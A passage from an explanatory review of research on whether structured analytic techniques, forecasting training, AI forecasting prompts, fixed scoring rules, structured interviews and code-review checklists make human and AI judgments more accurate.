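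Testing professionals against their own normal practice makes the result more relevant to an agency than a test on students would be. But analysts on SWARM got new software, a new structured technique called "Contending Analyses" and a group to work with all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. That may not matter to an agency deciding whether to adopt the whole package, but somebody designing a review form can't conclude that the structured technique was responsible, since letting analysts read and criticise each other's drafts might have achieved much the same.

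As with TRACE, the outcome was how well the reports were reasoned. IARPA also mentions a practical success, in which about 100 Australian researchers used SWARM to write a report in three weeks on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. This is good evidence that a large group can work on the platform under time pressure, but there was no comparison group and no score for the report's conclusions.

### BARD and the contribution of the group

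BARD, the Monash team's system, has the best evidence on accuracy because its test problems had correct answers. It is built around causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. Users decide what causes what and enter the probabilities, and the software works out what those beliefs imply.

Suppose a lawn gets wet only if it rains or a sprinkler runs, and that these happen independently with probabilities of 30% and 20%. The probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Finding the lawn wet therefore raises the probability that the sprinkler ran from 20% to 0.20/0.44, or 45%. If we then learn that it rained, the probability should drop back to 20%, because the rain is enough to explain the water. People find this last adjustment difficult, but a network makes it automatically.

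BARD combines these networks with the Delphi technique, in which members of a group contribute anonymously, see one another's answers and revise their own. Analysts must publish their work on each step before they can see anyone else's. They then discuss the answers, rate each other's reports and submit one report for the group.

The BARD researchers randomly assigned 256 paid participants to work alone or in teams. The 58 who worked alone used Google's office software and were trained in pen-and-paper methods for calculating probabilities. The other 198 formed 25 teams that used BARD. Everyone had five weeks to solve three problems. Markers gave points for correct answers and for observations that a good justification should include, so the score mixed accuracy with the completeness of the explanation. They also marked some reports disguised as coming from the other condition, and the disguise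 made no detectable difference.

The table shows the results alongside those of two smaller experiments by the same team. Glass' Δ is like d but divides the difference by the spread of scores in the comparison group alone.

| Experiment | Comparison | What was scored | Glass' Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full BARD | Teams with BARD against individuals with ordinary software | Answers and justifications | 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 on the three problems |
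| SoloBARD | Individuals with BARD against individuals with Microsoft Word | Answers and justifications | 0.8 |
| SoloBARD | The same individuals | Answers only | 1.4 |
| Structure Delphi | Networks revised after seeing other people's against first attempts | The structure of the network | 0.5 to 1.3 |

The full experiment compared a team's report with an individual's, which gives teams an advantage. After dropouts, an average of 5.2 members per team took part each week. If five people write separate reports and quality follows a bell curve, the best report will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A team that could recognise its best report could therefore get a Δ of about 1.16 by submitting it, with no networks or discussion. If members' ratings had a correlation of only 0.5 with the true scores, the team would still get about half of that. This applies quite directly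 to BARD, because a team's coordinator could choose one analyst's report, and the software submitted the highest-rated report if the coordinator didn't send anything.

The researchers didn't test teams with ordinary software. *Individuals vs. BARD* argues that such teams would have been very unlikely to beat the BARD teams on these problems. That seems right, but teams with ordinary software might have closed much of the gap. The SWARM result has the same uncertainty if the analysts normally worked alone.

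SoloBARD avoids this problem because people worked alone in both conditions. Its result for answers only is also the clearest gain in accuracy from any CREATE project. Training may explain part of the gain, since BARD users learned how to build networks while the others received general advice on critical thinking. But the structure itself could plausibly help too, because a network won't run until the user has entered the base rates, and it then combines the evidence correctly. ACH requires no base rates and combines the evidence more crudely.

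The team also chose problems that were ideal for Bayesian networks and gave participants all the probabilities they needed. *Individuals vs. BARD* compares a network to a calculator, which gives the right result only if people enter the right numbers. In real work, analysts have to estimate those numbers and may leave out a cause altogether. The SoloBARD results are good evidence that software can correct mistakes in combining evidence, but much weaker evidence about problems where the hard part is knowing what to enter.

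### Diagramming an argument

Many oversight tasks don't involve probabilities. A reviewer may only need to decide whether a report's argument holds up, and a diagram of it might expose a missing step. In 1958, the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published the best-known scheme for diagramming arguments. In his example, the claim is that Harry is a British citizen. The grounds, or evidence, are that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant, the rule connecting the grounds to the claim, is that people born in Bermuda are generally British citizens.

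The scheme has three more parts. Backing supports the warrant and here consists of the relevant laws. A rebuttal is an exception, such as Harry having become an American, and a qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strong the claim is. A reviewer who tries to fill in all six parts may notice that an author gave plenty of evidence but never said why it supports the conclusion.

Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, tested the Toulmin scheme at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Twenty-two employees with an interest in intelligence analysis each read one of two articles, on US health care or the future of the Saudi monarchy. The researchers had edited both articles to look reasonable but contain serious flaws, such as failing to address obvious objections. Participants rated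 how sound the argument was on a five-point scale, completed a short tutorial, filled in a Toulmin template for the article and rated the argument again.

Ratings of the health care article became more critical by 0.6 points, as they should have, while ratings of the Saudi article hardly changed. The researchers had written the Saudi article to follow Toulmin's scheme closely, so they suggest that the template may help most when an argument is badly organised. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only 12 people rated the health care article, and the improvement was significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for change only in the predicted direction. On the more common two-sided test, a change that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

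The experiment also had no group that reread the article without a template. Participants spent an average of 44 minutes on the template and second rating, and another careful look at the article may have been enough to make them more critical. Both articles had real flaws, so the experiment roughly measured accuracy on faulty work. Without a sound article for comparison, it could not show whether participants' judgment had improved or they had only become harsher.

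Participants' diagrams of the same text varied widely. Ten people diagrammed the Saudi article, which the researchers had designed to be easy to diagram, and their diagrams ranged from 1 to 22 separate grounds, from 0 to 9 rebuttals, and from 98 to 1,205 words in total. If one reviewer lists a single ground and another lists 22, a supervisor can't compare their diagrams part by part to find where they disagree.

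The diagrams were not always a good substitute for the text. In the second half of the experiment, participants saw someone else's diagram of the article they had not read, rated the argument, and then read the article. They judged the health care argument 1.2 points less sound from the diagram than from the article. The people who understood the diagrams least showed the largest differences, so Cheikes and colleagues think that participants mostly found the diagrams confusing, though they may instead have been seeing real weaknesses more clearly.

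A later experiment gave users of a crowdsourcing platform templates based partly on Toulmin's scheme. Other users rated the resulting arguments as worse on several measures, including emotional appeal and timeliness. These ratings are weak evidence about the arguments' logic, though, and users' votes for or against an argument depended more on whether they agreed with it than on its quality.

Teaching people to map arguments may be more useful than giving them a template for the first time during a review. *Individuals vs. BARD* cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Alvarez Ortiz, in which one-semester courses that used argument mapping improved critical-thinking scores by up to about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses. That is a substantial gain, but students on such courses may also get more practice and feedback, and the tests measured general skill rather than whether drawing a map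 makes a particular judgment more accurate.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate supplies objections that a reviewer using a template would have to think of alone. Devil's advocacy was one of the techniques favoured in Coulthart's review. Much of the research on it consists of laboratory experiments on business decisions, in which some participants receive an expert's recommendation and others also receive a critique of its assumptions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that people who received the critique did better.

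Some of these experiments, including one that Schwenk and Cosier published in 1980, measured how well people made predictions, so part of the evidence is about accuracy. When people read the critique by themselves, collaboration can't explain a benefit, but the critique's content could, because it includes arguments and information that people without the critique never see. The comparison supports having a critique, but it does not show that assigning somebody to disagree works as well as finding somebody who really does.

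Two experiments suggest that assigned dissent works less well than real disagreement. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority view with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. Groups produced more and better solutions with sincere dissent than with any version of the assigned role. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied which further information 201 employees and managers asked for when working in groups of three. Members of some groups had initially preferred the same option, while members of others had disagreed. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from favouring information that supported their preferred option.

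The first experiment assessed the solutions people came up with and the second assessed their search for information, so neither measured whether groups reached a correct answer. Sincerity could still matter, because colleagues may discount objections from someone who is only playing a part, and a person who believes an objection is likely to know more arguments for it and defend it longer.

A manager can't order people to disagree sincerely, but can ask for their views separately before a meeting and choose reviewers who disagree. If everyone agrees, an assigned critic may be the best option left, but that critic will also find objections to sound work. To measure the harm this does, experimenters need to include good recommendations as well as bad ones and count how often a critique leads people to abandon the right decision.

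## Which kinds of structure help forecasters?

The tribe experiment rested on one invented question, and the CREATE teams mostly scored how well people reasoned. Forecasting offers a cleaner test. Anyone can check on 1 January whether Italy's prime minister has left office, for example, so researchers can score every forecast about it without relying on experts' opinions. The same people can also answer dozens of questions, so luck matters less. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe such contests as a level playing field for comparing individuals, teams and algorithms. Results from forecasting apply less directly to judgments that no event will settle, such as whether a long report is well argued.

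### Training, teamwork and selection

In 2011 IARPA began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, built randomised experiments into its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the project's first two years, which covered 199 questions. In the first year, some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. Within each of these groups, people received training in probability, training in scenarios, or no training.

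Both kinds of training took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to look for similar past cases, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid probabilities that sum to more than one. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), scenario training closely resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received.

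The table shows average Brier scores in the first year for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life. Lower is better, and 2 is the worst possible score.

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Probability training improved scores by 0.03 to 0.05, and working in a team rather than alone improved them by 0.06 or 0.07. Scenario training did little at this stage, though over the whole year it was significantly better than no training.

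In the second year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters into teams of their own. These 60 "superforecasters" scored 0.19 in the middle two weeks, compared with 0.28 for ordinary teams with probability training. If their first-year success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average, but they didn't. However, they were also working with other excellent forecasters, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from picking good people and how much came from putting them together.

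Chang and colleagues followed the training for all four years. Among people who worked alone, probability training improved Brier scores by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Scenario training improved them by 11% in the first year, after which the project merged the two courses. The third-year course added a module on political science, and the gain did not grow, but the volunteers and questions had also changed. These figures include only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so they provide little evidence about people who lose interest.

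The training may have worked partly by making people put in more effort. In the first year, trained forecasters updated their forecasts more often, and people who updated more were more accurate. Mellers and colleagues still found a benefit from training after adjusting for how often and how early people made forecasts.

### What accurate forecasters wrote

By the third year the course had ten principles, from using statistical models to considering how political institutions work. The principle most clearly linked to accuracy was using comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often something happens.

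*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between June and September 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, which could support almost any probability. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017, which gives at least a rough idea of how often such launches happen.

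In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts were more accurate when people ticked the box for comparison classes. Forecasts with the post-mortem box ticked were less accurate, probably because people tend to write a post-mortem after a bad forecast.

Ticking a box is easy, so Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to detect comparison classes in the forecasters' explanations. Across 69,263 explanations from the four years, forecasters who used more comparison classes were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. Weighing competing considerations in explanations also correlated with accuracy, at 0.28. In the fourth year, the program's score correlated with accuracy at 0.33, compared with only 0.15 for the forecasters' own ticks.

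A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, and good forecasters may do many other things well. The program was crude, since it relied on words such as "average", "year" and "past". Training raised the program's scores for explanations by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for length. So training changed what people wrote in the expected direction, but there is no proof that comparison classes produced most of the gain in accuracy.

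### One forecast made in two ways

A real forecast shows how a forecaster can start with a base rate and then adjust it. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) asked an AI system whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The overnight price was $296.71, so the shares had to rise by about 1.1%. The system assumed that the shares were as likely to rise as to fall and that a typical daily movement was 1.53%. Those assumptions gave a 23.6% chance of closing above $300.

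The system then adjusted for three facts this calculation had left out. It converted the probability to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and multiplied the odds once for each fact.

| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | | 0.309 | 23.6% |
| Stock index futures were falling | 0.85 | 0.263 | 20.8% |
| The shares had repeatedly failed to stay above $300 | 0.78 | 0.205 | 17.0% |
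| Apple had reported strong results | 1.12 | 0.229 | 18.7% |

The shares did not close above $300. Three AI research agents that wrote ordinary prose reports had put the chance at 43%, 45% and 75%. One outcome can't show that the table's estimate of 19% was right, but a reader can see how it was reached and dispute any line.

A forecaster can also split the same question into two steps, because the shares must reach $300 before they can close above it. If the price is equally likely to move either way after reaching $300, it will close above that level on half of the days it gets there. The chance of reaching $300 must therefore be twice 23.6%, or 47.2%, and multiplying that by 50% gives 23.6% again.

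The split is useful when there is separate evidence about one of the steps. Apple's shares had traded above $300 on four recent days but closed above it on only one. If a forecaster therefore lowers the second step from 50% to 40%, the answer falls to 19%. Using the four-day rate of 25% instead gives 12%. The second number must be the chance of a close above $300 *given that* the price gets there. Multiplying 47.2% by the overall chance of a close above $300, 23.6%, wrongly gives 11%, because it counts the chance of reaching $300 twice.

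Small errors grow quickly in a longer chain. Suppose an event requires five steps, each with an 80% chance once the previous one has happened. The event's probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 33%. A forecaster who overestimates each step by a tenth, at 88%, will get 53%, which is about three-fifths too high. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the answer will typically be off by closer to a fifth. The larger error is likely when something pushes every estimate the same way, as when each step of a detailed story sounds plausible. A chain can also give too low an answer if the event could happen in a way the forecaster didn't list.

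So splitting a question into steps should help when people know more about the steps than about the whole question, and hurt when they have to guess each step. The Good Judgment Project did not test splitting separately; its scenario training included decision trees along with much other material.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested three prompts that told AI models to break a forecast into parts by event, by period of time, or by rough estimates of the quantities involved. Compared with a plain request for a probability, the prompts changed Brier scores by between −0.008 and +0.008, and none of the changes was significant. Splitting forecasts might still have helped on some questions and hurt on others.

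A more elaborate prompt, written by superforecasters, clearly made the models' forecasts worse, by 0.023. It told the model to name two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and then settle on final odds. It didn't include a step for estimating how likely each statement was, or the odds of the event if the statement were false, and the estimates can't be combined correctly without those numbers. Suppose an event has a 60% chance if a treaty passes and a 20% chance if it fails. If the treaty has only a 10% chance of passing, the event's probability is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, or 24%. A forecaster who focuses on the 60% will give a forecast that is much too high. The models may have made a similar mistake, since their average forecast was 50% with this prompt, compared with 42% to 45% across all prompts, depending on the model.

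### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

An organisation with several forecasters can average their answers, so any other group procedure has to be more accurate than that average to be worth using. If three people give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.117. The squared error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09. Whenever forecasters disagree, the squared error of their average forecast is lower than the mean of their individual squared errors.

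Delphi, the procedure that BARD adapted, adds anonymous rounds of feedback and revision. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each person makes a private estimate, the group compares and discusses the answers, and each person makes a second private estimate. A coordinator averages the second estimates. The private first round should limit anchoring on an early or confident speaker, and the group doesn't have to agree.

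Two conditions in the Good Judgment Project resembled parts of these protocols, although it did not test either one. In the first, people could see others' forecasts, similar to the numerical feedback in Delphi, and they were more accurate than people who could not. In the second, people worked in teams where they could share news, explain their reasoning and criticise each other. Team members did better still, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. Discussion seems to have helped more than seeing others' forecasts alone, although the teams had also received extra training in how to work together.

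However, these are individuals' scores, and individuals who move towards the group's view gain some of the benefit of averaging. To find out whether discussion is worth the time, researchers would need to compare the average of a group's first estimates with the average of its second. Training may also add little for an organisation that can already average many people's forecasts, even if it helps one person working alone. In the project's fourth year, the average forecast of trained people had a Brier score of 0.28 and that of untrained people 0.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

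### Structured prompts for AI forecasters

Researchers can have an AI model answer the same questions under dozens of different instructions, which would be impractical with people. Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 prompts with a plain prompt, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions whose outcomes became known that December. Average Brier scores were around 0.21, on a version of the scale where 1 is the worst score and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

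In the main analysis, no prompt significantly improved accuracy. Asking models to start with the historical frequency of similar events improved scores by 0.011, and asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen improved them by 0.014. Both gains were significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored the tendency of forecasts on the same question to be wrong together. Two prompts clearly reduced accuracy. Telling models to use Bayesian reasoning worsened scores by 0.030, and telling them to propose several answers, evaluate them and select one worsened scores by 0.033. The Bayesian prompt also moved forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt did, so it may have made the models more confident without improving their knowledge.

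The newer results from Cao and colleagues are much more favorable to structure. Their system, AuditForecast, has to produce a report like the Apple example. It picks a statistical model for the question, searches for the numbers the model needs, and computes a base probability. It then lists further factors, checks that none of them repeats the base rate or another factor, and gives each a multiplier. Cao and colleagues compared this with letting the same AI models search and reason freely, using Polymarket and Kalshi prediction-market questions that closed in April and May 2026.

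| Model | Market | Free search | Required form | Market's own forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |

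The form improved every model on both markets. With GPT-5.4 on Polymarket, the score improved from 0.160 to 0.126 on cryptocurrency questions but only from 0.254 to 0.252 on sports questions, where the system did no better than always answering 50%. Cryptocurrency prices come with plenty of data and a standard way of modelling them.

Most of the accuracy on price questions came from the base probability. On 369 of them, the base probability scored 0.098 by itself and 0.094 with the adjustments. A looser form, in which GPT-5.4 listed evidence, weighted each item and combined the weights however it liked, did worse than AuditForecast on a later set of Polymarket questions (0.124 against 0.115). With the looser form, the model almost always started from 50% instead of a base rate. Cao and colleagues did not run free search on these questions, so we don't know whether the looser form was better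 than no form.

People who used ACH tended to count correlated clues twice, and AuditForecast's check for overlapping factors addresses the same problem. In the cases where AuditForecast merged overlapping factors, it kept an average of 1.1 adjustments and scored 0.088. Without the check, it kept 2.6 and scored 0.104. The test covered only 37 events, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Better models and a different task may explain why odds and multipliers helped in 2026 when a Bayesian prompt did harm in 2024. The older models had only the question to work from and had to make up any numbers they used. AuditForecast looks up real prices and runs code to do the arithmetic. The BARD experiments had the same two advantages.

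Other kinds of required record-keeping have done less for accuracy. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast the same events at successive dates. Tools for finding and reading news improved the Brier scores of all 12. A notebook in which models recorded their current view, the evidence and open questions for next time improved the scores of only six, though it cut the typical cost of research by 24%. Making forecasts obey the rules of probability may not help much either. In one test in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), three measures of inconsistency fell by 79% to 87%, but the Brier score improved by only 3%.

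### A lesson or a form

The Good Judgment Project taught people what to consider and then let them work as they wished, whereas AuditForecast must complete every field before it can give an answer. The project's gains are therefore evidence that a short lesson helps forecasters, not that making them document each step does.

The fourth year came closer to testing the second idea. Karvetski and colleagues describe how the project judged some trained forecasters on how well their explanations followed the course's principles, some on accuracy, and some on both. The average forecast of the people judged on their explanations had a Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.28 for those judged on accuracy and 0.30 for those judged on both. The gap between the first two groups widened during the season. People judged on their explanations may have put effort into looking methodical. They also didn't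 receive their accuracy scores until the season ended, so they had less chance to learn from mistakes.

But their explanations were more useful to others. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of viewings, compared with 8.2% for explanations by people judged on accuracy, and the changes were just as likely to be improvements. Requiring people to show their reasoning could therefore be worthwhile when someone else has to use their judgment, even if it makes their own forecasts slightly less accurate.

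The type of task may matter too. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* reports three studies in which evaluating people on their process improved their judgments in simple tasks but lost its advantage in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Many questions about world politics seem more like the complex tasks.

AI models can also learn good forecasting habits without a form to fill in. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), a model explicitly started from a base rate in 9% of its answers before it was trained to forecast and in 50% afterwards. Its accuracy also improved, though, as with people, the improvement may have had other causes. A model that has learned when a base rate is useful could leave it out when no past case is comparable, whereas a mandatory field would make it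 supply a number anyway.

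## Do checklists and rubrics make human reviewers more accurate?

Events eventually settle most forecasting questions, but reviewers usually judge things that already exist, such as job applications, code or scientific papers, and often never learn whether they were right. Researchers can still measure reviewers' accuracy by following the careers of the people hired or by planting errors in the code or papers.

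### Scoring the parts before the whole

A common recommendation is for reviewers to score several aspects of the work separately, put off any overall verdict until they have finished, and then combine the scores using a rule fixed in advance.

Separate scoring is meant to limit the halo effect, in which one strong impression influences every other judgement. For example, a reviewer who likes a report's opening pages might decide it is worth about 8 out of 10, then move each later score halfway towards 8.

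| Criterion | Scored independently | Pulled towards a first impression of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 8 | 8 |
| Evidence | 4 | 6 |
| Logic | 5 | 6.5 |
| Treatment of alternatives | 3 | 5.5 |
| Average | 5 | 6.5 |

If the pass mark is 6, the report passes on the first impression alone. To prevent this, an organisation can give each criterion to a different person, or have one person score the evidence in every report before looking at the logic in any of them.

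Independent scores also let random errors cancel out. If each of the four scores is typically off by 2 points and the errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by 2/√4, or 1 point. If a single impression drives all four scores, they share an error and the average is still off by 2. A form with many boxes therefore adds little accuracy if the reviewer decides the verdict first and fills in the boxes to match.

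The fixed rule keeps the weighting consistent. Suppose report A scores 8 for writing and 4 for evidence, while report B scores 5 and 7. If evidence counts double, B wins with a weighted average of 6.3 to A's 5.3. A reviewer who has just struggled through a badly written report might count writing double without noticing, and A would win by 6.7 to 5.7.

A bad rule leads reviewers to make the same mistake every time they apply it. For example, the tally used in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) ignores base rates. Some faults should also lead to outright rejection, not just a lower score.

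### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the main line of research on fixed rules with a 1954 book that compared two ways of combining information about a person, for example to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls them "clinical" and "mechanical". In the clinical method, people think the case over informally and sometimes discuss it with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a formal procedure such as an equation.

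*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical predictions in only 6% to 16%. The two were about equally accurate in the rest. Clinicians did worse relative to mechanical prediction when they had information from an interview.

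This is good evidence for combining information by a fixed rule, because the comparison is about how people put information together rather than what they look at. It applies less directly to a typical review form, because researchers usually worked out a formula's weights from past cases with known outcomes, while a form's designer usually has to guess them. Guessing may not be a serious problem. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that formulas often beat experts even when every factor has the same weight. Choosing factors that predict the outcome matters more than getting the weights right.

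Meehl recognised one clear exception. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Reviewers sometimes have such decisive information, so forbidding them from overriding the total would be unwise. But if they can override it whenever they like, they may find exceptions too often and lose the benefit of the rule.

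### Structured job interviews

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a set scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer decides what to ask during the conversation. Psychologists have studied the difference for decades. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) analyzed 245 correlations from 86,311 people.

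The usual measure is the correlation between interview scores and later job performance. It is hard to estimate because employers only see how the people they hire perform, and those people tend to have similar scores, which weakens the correlation. Researchers corrected for this, but Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that the corrections were often far too large. Researchers had taken the correction from studies of applicants and also applied it to studies of current employees, which made up about 80% of the studies and in which the problem is usually small.

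*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the revised estimates with the influential ones from 1998.

| Type of interview | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Unstructured | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Structured interviews now have the highest average correlation with job performance of all the selection methods in the comparison, ahead of tests of job knowledge and general mental ability. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two random applicants will turn out to be the better worker about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% of the time with an unstructured one, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

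Some psychologists dispute the new corrections, but structured interviews predict better than unstructured ones under both the old figures and the new ones. It is harder to say which part of the structure is responsible, because the two kinds of interview differ in their questions as well as in how interviewers score the answers, and McDaniel and colleagues found that an interview's content affects how well it predicts. Results also vary a lot between employers, so a good unstructured interview can easily predict better than a poor structured one.

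Daniel Kahneman had tried a similar format in the 1950s, when he redesigned interviews for the Israeli army. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each one before moving on to the next. As he recounted in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the interviewers' earlier overall impressions had. The interviewers had complained about being turned into robots, so he also let them close their eyes at the end and give a score based on intuition. That score predicted performance about as well as the sum did.

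Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony built on this experience in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), which proposed the Mediating Assessments Protocol for decisions such as whether to buy a company. A committee first lists the assessments that the decision depends on. Different people then make each assessment from the facts, as independently as possible, and the committee discusses them one by one. The committee considers the decision as a whole only after these discussions, and it may use its judgment instead of a formula.

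The article did not report a controlled trial of the protocol. Research on its parts, especially structured interviews, provides decent indirect evidence for delaying the verdict and scoring each part separately, at least in hiring. The final step, in which the committee reaches a verdict by intuition, is more doubtful. The army result suggests that intuition can be as good as adding up the scores once people have assessed each part carefully, but the research on formulas suggests that people will often do worse. A company using the protocol could easily test this by recording both the total score and the committee's verdict and checking which better predicts outcomes.

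### Checklists for reviewing code

In software, researchers can measure reviewers' accuracy by planting bugs and counting how many each reviewer finds. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It copied users' unencrypted passwords into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

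The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group received no special instructions, and a second was told to look for security problems. The other two were also told to look for security problems, and one received a general checklist while the other received a tailored one. The general checklist had 22 questions from a widely used security guide. The tailored checklist had seven questions, all relevant to this code, including some that pointed to the two flaws.

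| Instructions | Developers | Found the password leak | Found the weak protection | Share of all flaws found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% | 12% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% | 54% |
| The same, with general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| The same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% | 57% |

One sentence of instruction more than quadrupled the share of flaws that developers found, and the checklists added little or nothing to that. (The paper's "eight times more likely" figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.) If Braz and colleagues had compared only the checklists with ordinary review, they could easily have credited the checklists with a large improvement.

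The tailored checklist could still help modestly. For the weak password protection, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 percentage points worse than the instruction alone to 28 points better. But more than half of the people with the tailored checklist missed the password leak, even though one of the checklist's seven questions pointed to it.

Some developers said they hadn't paid enough attention to the relevant part of the code, and others said they didn't know enough about security. One developer considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. A checklist can remind people to ask whether a method is safe, but it won't help much if they don't know the answer. Of the 76 developers with a checklist, 32 found it helpful, often because it made them look again.

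In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary review with two kinds of checklist. One, the guided checklist, led reviewers through the code step by step and showed them questions relevant to each part. The table gives the average share of bugs found by the 67 developers in the analysis.

| Code to review | No checklist | Checklist | Guided checklist |
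| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small change | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large change A | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large change B | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average total time | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

Most participants had little experience of reviewing code, and they missed more than 90% of the bugs whichever method they used, which makes the methods hard to compare. Across all three tasks, the ordinary checklist's advantage was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 9.9. In some analyses, the guided checklist did better for the small change and the ordinary one for large change B, but the researchers ran many comparisons and found no strong overall relationship.

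Wurzel Gonçalves told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that a guided checklist doesn't help with complex code because it "limits the individual approach". This fits the Syracuse team's finding that analysts reasoned better when they could choose the order of their steps. The explanation could well be right, but a difference between 4.0% and 2.3% in groups of 23 and 15 people is weak evidence for it. The extra half hour may be a better reason to be cautious about guided checklists.

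Earlier experiments had mixed results. Braz and colleagues' review of this research describes one experiment in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. However, Akinola and Osofisan's *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no significant difference between reading code with a checklist and without one, and two experiments on software specifications had the same result. So checklists sometimes help software reviewers, but they may not help much, particularly if the reviewers already know what kind of fault they are looking for.

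### Journal reviewers

Medical researchers have agreed on lists of what a paper should report. The CONSORT list for clinical trials, for instance, includes how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Journals can give reviewers these lists in the hope that they will notice what is missing from a paper.

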